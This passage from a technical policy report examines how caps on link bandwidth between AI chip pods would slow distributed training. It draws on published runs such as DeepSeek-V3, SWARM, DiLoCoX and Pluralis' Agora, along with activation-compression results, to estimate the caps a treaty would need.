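The closest real case of capped AI chips comes from a US export rule of October 2022. The rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip exceeded a computing performance threshold and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. Nvidia's H100 met both conditions, so Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, with links slow enough to stay under the 600 GB/s threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

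### What the H800 lost

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the H800 with the H100. NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a server, runs at 400 GB/s on the H800 and 900 GB/s on the H100, counting both directions. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, but just as fast at 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

The links between servers also kept their full speed. Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand network cards, one per GPU, which is the same speed per GPU as in ordinary H100 clusters. A cap on pods would do the opposite of the export rule and slow only the outside links.

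DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which would have relied most on the slower NVLink. It used 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Spreading the experts put heavy traffic on InfiniBand, since the eight experts chosen for a token could be in eight different servers.

The model therefore limits each token to experts in at most four servers. The software sends the token's vector once to each of these servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink passes it on to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, NVLink delivers 160 GB/s in practice and InfiniBand 50 GB/s, so NVLink can pass a vector to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver it. Eight experts in four servers average only two per server, so the slowed NVLink still had spare capacity, and InfiniBand, which the export rule had not restricted, was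 the tighter limit.

DeepSeek also sent the vectors to the experts as 8-bit numbers. The results came back as 16-bit numbers to preserve accuracy, so the round trip took three bytes per number instead of four. In tests on two smaller models, DeepSeek's full 8-bit training method kept the loss within 0.25% of 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues also tried a logarithmic format for the return trip and found that 10 bits worked about as well as 16. They dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange.

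The DualPipe schedule overlapped the remaining transfers with computation. Managing the transfers used 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, making them unavailable for training calculations.

Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, and the later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. During pre-training, each GPU processed about 1,540 tokens per second. At the 250 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give, each H800 sustained about 386 TFLOP/s.

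That is close to the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta got from its H100s, but the comparison is loose because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed, while mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. DeepSeek did not publish a run of V3 on H100s, so there is no baseline for calculating a recovered fraction.

### Why a mild cap says little about a severe one

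Overlapping transfers with computation worked for DeepSeek because the two took about the same time. If the links between servers had been a thousand times slower, overlap could have hidden only about a thousandth of the transfer time. Lucid Computing's proposed cap of about 14 Mb/s per GPU is roughly 29,000 times lower than the 400 Gb/s in DeepSeek's cluster.

A developer under such a cap would need a different layout. V3's experts sent up to 5 MB per token between servers in the forward pass alone, about 350 times the size of the vector that crosses a stage boundary. Pods of 128 GPUs could keep this traffic inside, because DeepSeek assigned 128 GPUs to each position in its pipeline. The vectors passing between stages would still need about 360 Gb/s per link at DeepSeek's training speed. On 1 Gb/s links, the same pipeline would run at about 0.3% of that speed unless the developer compressed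 the activations.

The US government dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. The new rule relied on total computing performance, in some cases together with performance per unit of chip area, and it covered the H800. Under the old rule, a manufacturer could make a chip exportable by slowing its links without reducing its computing performance.

The number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

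### SWARM on 400 small GPUs

SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023) is an early example of pipeline training over links that really were slow. The run used 400 T4 GPUs on preemptible cloud machines, which the provider can take back at any time. A T4's peak speed is about a fifteenth of an H100's.

Many single-GPU machines held copies of each pipeline stage. For every microbatch, a scheduling program picked one machine per stage, favouring the faster ones, and sent the work elsewhere if a machine disappeared. Machines also moved to stages that were short of capacity. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real machine departures and arrivals, this rebalancing kept throughput at 96% of the best possible, compared with 83% without it.

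The model had three stages of 16 layers each, and all the layers in a stage used the same weights. It had only 1.01 billion parameters but needed as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion. Sharing weights reduces the size of the weight gradients but not the activation traffic. The machines sent activations and their gradients as 8-bit numbers.

Ryabinin and colleagues estimated the speed without network limits by running a stage on a single server and scaling up the result.

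| GPUs | Layers | Samples/s | Estimate without network limits | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | Shared weights | 17.6 | 19.2 | 92% |
| 400 T4s | Ordinary | 8.8 | 19.3 | 46% |
| 56 A100s | Shared weights | 16.9 | 25.5 | 66% |
| 56 A100s | Ordinary | 8.0 | 25.1 | 32% |

The A100s reached a smaller share than the T4s in both cases, as expected for faster chips on similar links. Ordinary layers halved the speed, possibly because they have far more weight gradients to average.

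The paper's abstract describes the network as slower than 200 Mb/s, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%. In the paper's measurements, a T4 in the middle stage needed 318 Mb/s for uploads and 398 Mb/s for downloads to stay fully busy, plus about 100 Mb/s for gradient averaging and other traffic. The 92% probably applies to somewhat faster links.

Latency reduced performance more here than in Chen and colleagues' simulations of two data centres. In the 500 Mb/s test at GPT-3's width, GPU use fell from 82% to 60% with a round-trip latency of 100 milliseconds and to 49% with 200 milliseconds. Each microbatch held only 512 tokens, which left little computation to hide the delay. The effect of latency also depended on the schedule. In a separate test with 16 V100s and layers of the same width, a latency of about 100 milliseconds slowed GPipe by 33% and SWARM by 11%.

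To check quality, Ryabinin and colleagues trained with the T4s for about four weeks and compared the result with data-parallel training on 128 A100s. The loss curves were similar, but this comparison does not measure what the model lost by having 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion for the same amount of computation.

### DiLoCoX and 107 billion parameters

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen1.5 with 107 billion parameters on 160 A800s, which are A100s that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market. They used software to limit the links to 1 Gb/s.

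Each replica in DiLoCoX is a pipeline, and each GPU stores the inner and outer optimiser data only for its own stage. The replicas take 125 local steps, then compress their outer gradients by replacing each matrix with smaller ones, which roughly halves the data, and sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16. They take the next 125 steps during this exchange, so each averaged update arrives one round late. Qi and colleagues report 1,000-fold total compression (125 × 2 × 4), but the factor of 125 comes from exchanging gradients less often, so each message is only about eight times smaller than the uncompressed gradients.

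The 1 Gb/s limit applied to data-parallel traffic. In the layout the paper illustrates, each pipeline stays inside one cluster and only the outer gradients travel between clusters. The run therefore tested synchronising separate pipelines over slow links, but not stage boundaries on those links. At the speed the run reached, however, uncompressed activations would have needed only about 0.5 Gb/s.

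| Training method on 1 Gb/s links | Tokens/s | Loss after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronising at every step | 10.4 | 3.90 |
| DiLoCoX without gradient compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 2,197 | 4.15 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |

The paper's headline 357-fold speedup compares the first and last rows. Both rows report runs on the slow links, so the speedup is not a recovered fraction.

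The table allows a rough estimate of DiLoCoX's uncapped speed. Without overlap, a token takes 0.455 milliseconds, the sum of the computing and transfer times. With overlap, it takes 0.268 milliseconds, and neither part can be longer than that. The computing time must then be between 0.187 and 0.268 milliseconds, so the same software would process between 3,700 and 5,300 tokens per second if transfers took no time. By this estimate, DiLoCoX reached at least 70% of its uncapped speed.

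But that uncapped speed is very low for 160 such GPUs, since even 5,300 tokens per second would be only about 21 TFLOP/s per GPU. Narayanan and colleagues sustained 163 TFLOP/s per A100 on their trillion-parameter model, counting repeated forward passes. The 1 Gb/s link therefore looks more adequate here than it would in a well-tuned cluster.

The loss of quality that Qi and colleagues call negligible is a gap of 0.30 nats per token, as large as the worst ResBM gap in the tests by Aboudib and colleagues. Gradient compression accounts for 0.18 of the gap and overlap for 0.05. The gap was 0.21 in a second test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both runs were still early in training. Charles and colleagues' 35-million-parameter models reached losses of about 3.5, though on different text.

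### The Agora run

Pluralis' public training run is the most complete test so far of pipeline stages on slow links. It lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and 330 machines from outside the company took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Most had consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s and a latency of at most 80 milliseconds. The median download speed was 703 Mb/s.

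Contributors ran only the five middle stages of the model. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own data-centre machines and also supplied four machines for each middle stage. Separate programs called trainers relayed activations from one stage to the next and kept a copy, which they sent back to the stage for the backward pass.

Avraham and colleagues calculated that a contributor would need 186 Mb/s in the worst case. About 40 Mb/s of this is for compressed activations and their gradients, and the rest is for bursts of weight averaging, in which the machines holding the same stage exchanged 5% of their weights every 20 steps. In tests before the run, these exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 Mb/s than at 200 Mb/s.

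#### Speed

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues divided this by the combined peak speed of all the GPUs and got 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of capacity, 63% of the figure for a centralised run on H100s. Because the centralised run trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different chips, the 63% is a comparison of hardware efficiency and only loosely resembles a recovered fraction.

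Slow links explain only part of the missing 37%. In the middle stages, a microbatch typically spent 139 milliseconds on communication and 276 on computation, so computation could hide most transfers. Machines with fast GPUs and slow connections did worse, with communication taking at least one and a half times as long as computation. Pluralis had also given the middle stages more GPUs than they needed, in case contributors left. The GPUs in those stages were busy less than half the time on average, compared with more than 80% in the first and last stages.

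Above the 200 Mb/s minimum, contributors with the fastest connections processed no more microbatches than those with the slowest. Latency appeared to matter more. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer microbatches than those with the shortest, but the high-latency machines also tended to have weaker GPUs.

These figures can be applied fairly directly to capped pods. Compression reduces each of the model's vectors from 5,120 numbers to about 51, and the software sent each number at 32 bits. If each stage had its own pod and sent its data straight to the next, 170,000 tokens per second would require about 280 Mb/s per link in each direction. A middle pod would use about 560 Mb/s of its uplink, which is under Lucid's cap of 1,000 Mb/s. However, the run's GPUs had a combined peak speed equal to that of only about 40 H100s.

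#### Quality

The final training loss was 2.41. The centralised reference run had a slightly lower loss than the public run, but it stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same restricted weights and sparse averaging, so the small gap between their losses doesn't measure any quality lost to subspace compression.

Copies of the same stage drift apart between averaging rounds, so each microbatch's backward pass has to use the same machines as its forward pass. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, sending the backward pass to other copies raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps. Pluralis also chose not to add machines to the last stage, although it was the slowest, because more copies would have increased the drift.

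### Training between data centres

Large developers already train across several sites, but over much faster links. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training the largest version in several data centres at once, with data parallelism between groups of chips and synchronisation at every step. Google's network was fast enough for this. The report gives a goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training steps, of 97%. This figure largely reflects quick recovery from hardware failures, and the report does not compare the run with one at a single site.

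Smaller groups have used ordinary connections and synchronised less often. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports training a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four workers on different continents. Each worker took 500 local steps between exchanges, which lasted about 67 minutes. At 16 bits per number, the model's outer gradients total 2.2 GB, which would take only about a minute and a half to send at 200 Mb/s.

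A more recent run had less encouraging results for quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) describes training one small model across three supercomputers with different hardware, networks and queues for computing time. The software was based on DiLoCo and let sites join or leave as their allotted time began and ended. With 1,000 local steps, communication added 6% to the running time.

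After 20,000 steps, the model's perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralised run, a loss gap of about 0.21 nats per token. Douillard and colleagues had found that 1,000 local steps did little extra damage, so the long intervals alone may not explain the gap. The paper presents the method as a way to combine scattered allotments of computing time and does not claim that it competes with centralised training.

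The table also includes two runs from earlier in the report, Covenant-72B and Pluralis' test on 64 L4 GPUs. The L4 test is the only one in which the same chips also trained over fast links. "None" in the third column means the run has no speed baseline on uncapped links.

| Run and links | Measured speed | Uncapped speed baseline | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 H800s, 400 Gb/s per GPU between servers | 1,540 tokens/s per GPU | None | No comparison run on uncut chips |
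| SWARM, 400 T4s, a few hundred Mb/s | 92% of the baseline with shared weights, 46% with ordinary layers | Estimate from a single server | Loss curve similar to that of 128 A100s |
| DiLoCoX, 160 A800s, 1 Gb/s for data-parallel traffic | 3,728 tokens/s | None | Loss gap of 0.30 after 4,000 steps |
| Pluralis, 64 L4s, 60 to 350 Mb/s | About equal to the baseline | Same GPUs with at least 16 Gb/s | Loss curve matched the baseline's |
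| Agora, mostly consumer GPUs, at least 200 Mb/s | 170,000 tokens/s, 63% of the baseline per unit of peak computing speed | Different model on H100s | Slightly higher loss than a reference with the same compression |
| Covenant-72B, up to 20 participants with eight or more B200s each, internet links | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time, as reported | None | 67.1% on MMLU, no matched loss comparison |
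| Three supercomputers, 1,000 local steps | 6% communication overhead | None | Loss gap of 0.21 |

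## How much of an uncapped cluster's performance each cap leaves

Hardly any published run has a proper uncapped baseline, so estimating what a cap leaves means combining the link-rate formula with the measured compression ratios and loss gaps. For a single pipeline, the speed part is

recovered fraction = min(1, C × r / R) × u.

C is the link cap, r is the compression ratio, and R is the rate each link needs at full speed without compression (22 Gb/s in the running example). The factor u corrects for idle time. It is the share of time the bottleneck (link or chips) is busy under the cap, divided by the share of time the chips are busy in the baseline. The value of u is close to 1 with 2,048 microbatches per batch, and about 0.9 with 16 microbatches on uncompressed 1 Gb/s links.

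The table gives the recovered fraction for the four example pods when u is 1.

| Link cap | No compression | 4-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 0.0045% | 0.018% | 0.45% |
| 100 Mb/s | 0.45% | 1.8% | 45% |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.5% | 18% | 100% |
| 10 Gb/s | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 Gb/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a bandwidth cap, these 512 chips would take six years to process Llama's 16 trillion tokens. Capping each link at 1 Gb/s would raise that to about 130 years without compression, and capping it at 1 Mb/s would raise it to about 1,300 years with 100-fold compression.

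Capping each pod's total uplink, instead of each link, halves every entry below 100%, because a middle pod splits its uplink between two neighbours. It also lowers two entries from 100%, to 57% for uncompressed activations at 25 Gb/s and to 91% for 4-fold compression at 10 Gb/s.

The faster the pipeline, the smaller the fraction of uncapped performance each cap leaves. Sixteen pods of 128 chips in one pipeline need 88 Gb/s per link, so a 1 Gb/s cap without compression leaves 1.1% of uncapped performance instead of 4.5%.

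### A check against measured speeds

A real run can fall far below the formula's upper limit. Aboudib and colleagues tested an uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model that sends 8,192 bytes per token across each boundary, so an 80 Mb/s link can carry at most 1,220 tokens per second. They measured about 220, or 18% of the limit. The speedups they report for 400 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s imply about 1,100 and 2,700 tokens per second, also roughly 18% of each link's limit.

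Speed therefore fell in proportion to bandwidth, as the formula predicts, but from a lower starting point, probably because of the schedule. GPipe uses each link in only one direction at a time, which halves the limit, and a batch of 32 sequences is too small to keep eight stages busy. A better schedule would recover much of the lost speed, so a regulator should plan for the upper limit.

### Several pipelines

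A larger cluster also has to synchronise its pipelines, and under an uplink cap that traffic shares the connection with the activations. If R_w is the rate needed for weight synchronisation, the link term becomes

min(1, C / (R/r + R_w)),

where R now stands for the whole uplink's activation traffic.

Meta's 16,384 GPUs would make 32 of the example pipelines. With 100-fold compression, a middle pod needs 0.44 Gb/s for activations and their gradients. Streaming DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 4-bit messages adds 0.65 Gb/s, for a total of 1.09 Gb/s. An uplink cap of 1 Gb/s would then leave 92% of the cluster's uncapped speed, and a cap of 100 Mb/s would leave about 9%.

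### Converting a loss gap into lost data

Speed alone overstates what a developer gets, because hundredfold compression produces a worse model from the same amount of text. A scaling law converts the loss gap into training data. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. The best-known law of this kind comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, found that the original fit was poor, and estimated

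L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366.

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

For a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, the terms are 1.817, 0.281 and 0.458, which total 2.556. A gap of 0.25 raises the total to 2.806. An uncompressed model of the same size would reach that loss after 3.0 billion tokens, so compression raises the loss as much as removing 70% of the training data would. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives 72%. That fit used C4, the web text on which Aboudib and colleagues trained most of their models.

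The same gap of 0.25 matters much more at Llama's size. With 405 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the two reducible terms are 0.044 and 0.031. They add up to 0.075, less than a third of the gap, and the C4 fit gives the same sum. A 405-billion-parameter model with a loss 0.25 too high would be no better than an uncompressed 9-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens, which takes about 1/4,000 of the computation.

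The next table applies the law to gaps measured in earlier experiments. The last column assumes that each gap stays the same size in nats when the model grows to Llama's scale.

| Loss gap | Where it occurred | Data lost, 2 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | Data lost, 405 billion parameters, 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4-bit communication between stages | 1% | 16% |
| 0.005 | Staleness of one update | 3% | 34% |
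| 0.05 | MAPL, 8-fold | 25% | 93% |
| 0.08 | MAPL, 16-fold | 36% | 97% |
| 0.15 | ResBM at 8 billion parameters, about 100-fold | 54% | 99.2% |
| 0.25 | ResBM at 2 billion parameters, about 100-fold | 70% | 99.8% |

The last column is an extrapolation to a model 25 times larger than any in the data used to fit the law. The standard error on the 1.817 term is 0.03, which is 40% of the reducible loss at Llama's size. Loss per token also depends on the text and the vocabulary, so a gap measured on one dataset doesn't transfer exactly to another. These uncertainties don't change the main result that a moderate-looking gap in a small model would ruin a large one if it did not shrink.

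### Whether the gap shrinks with scale

For DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues showed that the penalty falls as models grow. No one has published a comparable study of activation compression.

The available evidence is mixed. The gap grew with model size in experiments by Obeidi and colleagues, but ResBM's gap was smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 2 billion. This may be because the larger ResBM model also had more layers between boundaries. When Aboudib and colleagues split the 2-billion-parameter model into four or two stages instead of eight, which also put more layers between boundaries, its loss moved much closer to the baseline's.

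Training both ResBM and the uncompressed model with Muon instead of AdamW narrowed the gap between them by 0.03 to 0.04. Switching optimisers didn't narrow the gap for subspace models, and adding layers to match ResBM's trainable parameter count didn't help them either.

ResBM's loss gap stayed roughly constant after the early part of training. A constant gap is equivalent to losing a growing share of the training data, because each additional token lowers the loss by less than the one before. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a gap of 0.25 is equivalent to losing 62% of the data after 5 billion tokens, 70% after 10 billion and 89% after 100 billion. Aboudib and colleagues see the constant gap as a sign that existing scaling laws could predict the results of compressed training.

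### Speed and quality together

Multiplying the recovered fraction by the share of data that remains gives a rough measure of useful training speed. The table shows this product for the four example pods with 1 Gb/s link caps. The fourth column assumes that Llama loses the same share of data to a method as the 2-billion-parameter model does, which would require the gap to shrink considerably with scale. The last column assumes that the gap doesn't shrink at all.

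| Method | Compression ratio | Speed | Useful speed if the gap shrinks | Useful speed if the gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 4-bit numbers with scales | 3.6 | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| MAPL | 8 | 36% | 27% | 2.6% |
| MAPL | 16 | 72% | 47% | 2.2% |
| ResBM | 100 | 100% | 30% to 46% | 0.2% to 0.8% |

A developer would choose the best method in whichever column turned out to be right, so a 1 Gb/s link cap leaves between 14% and 47% of the baseline's useful speed. A 100 Mb/s cap leaves 1.4% to 21%, and a 1 Mb/s cap leaves 0.01% to 0.2%.

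If the gap stays the same, hundredfold compression is worse than no compression at 1 Gb/s, and 4-bit communication is the best choice. The highest cap that holds training to a hundredth of its normal speed is then more than ten times higher than if the gap shrinks. Janson and colleagues tested no models above 1 billion parameters, so even the moderate compression ratios in the middle rows lack evidence at the scale a treaty would try to limit.

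### The 2,000-fold estimate

Scher and Thiergart estimated a 2,000-fold slowdown relative to Llama for a 128-pod pipeline under their 1 Mb/s cap. The slowdown is about 17-fold when the baseline is the same very deep model without a cap.

The factor of 17 has little practical meaning either, because training that model on that cluster would take about 1,600 years even without a cap. The model would have about 52 trillion parameters and, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would need about a quadrillion tokens. The uncapped cluster processes about 21,000 tokens per second.

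A better test uses a model the cluster could train. If the same 128 pods formed 32 pipelines of four and trained Llama with 100-fold compression, traffic between stages alone would slow the run about 220-fold under a link cap of 1 Mb/s, or 440-fold under an uplink cap.

Llama also fits in a single pod of this size, so a developer could skip the pipelines and train one replica per pod. With Covenant-72B's settings, each pod would process 11.8 million tokens in about 560 seconds and then send 11 GB. That requires 0.16 Gb/s of outgoing bandwidth, about 160 times the cap. These slowdowns all exceed the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted, so their 1 Mb/s cap is reasonable for models of this size, even though their pipeline comparison was faulty.

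The result for separate replicas is less certain than the one for pipelines, because replicas can train for longer between exchanges, whereas a pipeline has to send something for every token. At 1 Mb/s, sending the 11 GB takes about 25 hours, during which a pod could process 1.9 billion tokens, or roughly 14,000 of Meta's steps. Douillard and colleagues tested intervals of at most 2,000 local steps, so it is unknown how much quality would remain with an interval that long.

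### Lucid Computing's estimates

Lucid Computing analysed a larger case, a model with 60 trillion parameters that uses about 4 trillion of them for each token. Each pod is a rack of 72 GPUs with an uplink capped at 1 Gb/s. The model's parameters and optimiser data take 480 TB, which fills 36 racks.

The brief estimates that the cap alone, without its other restrictions, would cause a 220-fold slowdown. The figure is worth checking because Lucid is developing the verification technology that the brief describes, and an AI research tool drafted the appendix with the calculations. Each rack can process 12,000 tokens per second, so a pipeline of 36 can process 432,000. A middle rack receives 65,536 bytes of activations and activation gradients per token, so full speed requires 226 Gb/s. With the end racks' lighter traffic averaged in, the required bandwidth is about 220 times the cap. The brief's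 arithmetic is correct for uncompressed vectors.

Most of the appendix's assumptions favour the developer, including no idle time, no hardware failures and perfect overlap. Its assumptions about compression are much less favourable. It allows a factor of 4 and treats 8 as speculative, citing AQ-SGD's fine-tuning results, and it does not consider subspace models or ResBM. Fourfold compression reduces the slowdown to a factor of 55, and hundredfold compression to about 2. If the racks also use the slower memory attached to their CPUs, the model fits in 16 racks. The slowdown is then a factor of 94 without compression, and hundredfold compression removes it completely.

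These lower figures apply to the speed of one pipeline and leave out the loss of quality. Lucid's reference run uses about 440 racks, enough for 12 pipelines, which have to synchronise. The appendix ignores the time this traffic takes, which is reasonable only when activations are uncompressed. With 100 local steps of 4 million tokens and 8-bit outer gradients, each rack would send 1.7 TB per round and receive the same amount. This takes 3.7 hours at 1 Gb/s, while the computation takes 15 minutes without a cap. Together with the compressed activations, this would make the run about 17 times slower than without a cap. Sending 4-bit outer gradients would reduce the slowdown to about 9 times, and synchronising less often would reduce it further.

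Lucid's higher slowdown totals, from 350-fold to several thousandfold, depend on its router, which sends each request to a random rack. Data therefore often arrives at a rack that holds the wrong stage, and Lucid calculates that this multiplies traffic by 16 to 36. The 350-fold minimum assumes 16 racks, a 16-fold increase in traffic and fourfold compression. With hundredfold compression, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 15-fold.

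The 1 Gb/s cap is too high to deter training by itself if strong compression works at this scale. But if 4-bit communication is the practical limit, the cap alone slows a single pipeline about 55-fold.

### The four-GPU prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their prototype of such a cap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four A100s in two servers connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the 1 Mb/s proposal, supervised the project. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a separate prototype by Amodo, which limits the bandwidth of each tray of chips.

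In the baseline run, all four GPUs shared one copy of the model, so both parameters and gradients crossed between the servers at every step. In the second run, each server trained its own copy with DiLoCo and synchronised every 500 local steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Traffic reached 150 to 200 MB/s during synchronisation and was zero otherwise.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would prevent training from finishing in a reasonable time. They do not report a timed run under that limit, but their figures allow an estimate. The baseline's 10 TB would take about 83 minutes to send at 2 GB/s and 116 days at 1 MB/s. DiLoCo's 100 GB would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. If the DiLoCo run needed about as much computing time as the baseline, the limit would slow it roughly 20-fold.

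The result clearly supports the claim that DiLoCo needs far more bandwidth than text inference. Averaged over 83 minutes, 100 GB is 20 MB/s, or 2,000 times the 10 KB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for text inference. The test is less informative about stronger methods. They did not compress the outer gradients, which Streaming DiLoCo sends in 4 bits and SparseLoCo in far fewer. Their 8-billion-parameter model fits on one server, so no stage boundary had to cross the slow connection in the DiLoCo run. They also ran few requests, and a busy production server would produce much more inference traffic than 10 KB/s.

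### Where the cap would have to be

A useful cap must allow inference but make training impractical. The table shows, in Mb/s per pod, the uplink caps that would hold a pipeline to 1% of its uncapped speed, followed by the bandwidth that inference needs.

| | Llama on four pods of 128 H100s | Lucid's 60-trillion-parameter model on 36 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for 1%, no compression | 440 | 2,300 |
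| Cap for 1%, 4-fold compression | 110 | 570 |
| Cap for 1%, 100-fold compression | 4.4 | 23 |
| Text inference | 0.7 at the speeds Meta measured | 14, or 40 to 48 with overhead |
| Inference with many images | n/a | 240 to 480 |

If 4-bit communication is the strongest compression that works for large models, a cap can still permit every kind of inference in the table. For Lucid's racks, that cap would be a little over 500 Mb/s, about half of what the company proposes. If hundredfold compression works, a cap of 23 Mb/s would allow raw text, but not the ordinary overhead of encryption and web protocols or image-heavy work.

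Operators could compress the text traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect that this could bring a token below one bit, compared with the 17 bits in their calculation. Images and video would shrink less, because operators usually compress them already.

Setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing data would help more. Scher and Thiergart suggest this because inference often reads far more than it writes, but it also works well against pipelines. Whatever one stage receives, another must send, so the lower limit determines the pipeline's speed. In Lucid's analysis, a busy rack receives up to 60 MB/s of images but sends only 1 to 2 MB/s of text. An outgoing cap of 16 Mb/s (2 MB/s) would accommodate the text and hold the 36-rack pipeline to about 0.7% of its uncapped speed, even with hundredfold compression. The incoming cap could stay at 1 Gb/s, which would also keep model loading fast.

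Lucid estimates that racks returning embeddings, the long vectors that search systems use, send about 10 MB/s (80 Mb/s), so they would need a higher outgoing limit. At 80 Mb/s, the pipeline would recover 3.5% of its uncapped speed. Pods that generate images or video would also need a higher limit or a separate arrangement.

### How large a pod should be

Smaller pods make the cap easier to choose. If the total number of chips stays the same, shrinking the pods doesn't change the rate a pipeline needs per pod, but it reduces the inference traffic per pod because each pod serves fewer requests. Dividing the 512 example chips into 16 pods instead of four would let a regulator set the cap at a quarter of the level for the same kind of inference, and the recovered fraction would also fall to a quarter.

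The model being served sets a lower limit on pod size. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the best models needed around ten chips to fit in memory, but that operators gained efficiency from larger pods of perhaps 128. Lucid uses a 72-GPU rack because its reference model for inference has 6 trillion parameters, which take up 6 TB at one byte each.

Training takes much more memory than serving, which helps the regulator. At 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, training the same 6-trillion-parameter model would take 48 to 96 TB, or four to eight racks, so even a developer retraining a model of the size the racks already serve would have to send activations across the caps. The largest model a rack could train in its fast memory has about 1.7 trillion parameters, before counting room for activations.

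No cap slows training that stays inside one pod, so pod size also determines how much training can still run at full speed. A pod of 128 H100s can perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 115 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, which is more than three times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. One of Lucid's racks could do almost a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's training in a year. A treaty that aims to stop models of that size would need smaller pods or another way to limit training within them.

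### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The calculations so far concern pretraining, in which every token leads to a weight update. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training reinforces the successful ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that, because making the attempts is inference, limits on communication might slow this kind of training only a little. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about models that generate large amounts of text to train later models.

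If a share s of the computation is inference at full speed and the cap slows the rest by a factor k, the whole run becomes

s + (1 − s) × k

times slower. With k = 100, a run that is 80% inference is 21 times slower, and one that is 95% inference is 6 times slower.

The cap still limits how often pods can receive new weights. Llama's 810 GB take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s, far too long for regular updates, but less than two hours at 1 Gb/s. A drawback of the higher incoming limit suggested above is that it speeds up updates as well as initial loading.

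The cap is even less effective against fine-tuning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to LoRA, which trains only a small number of parameters. An update with 0.1% as many parameters as Llama would take less than two hours to send at 1 Mb/s and about six seconds at 1 Gb/s. If the model and fine-tuning data fit in one pod, nothing has to cross the capped links during training. Lucid therefore does not claim that its design prevents fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within a single pod.
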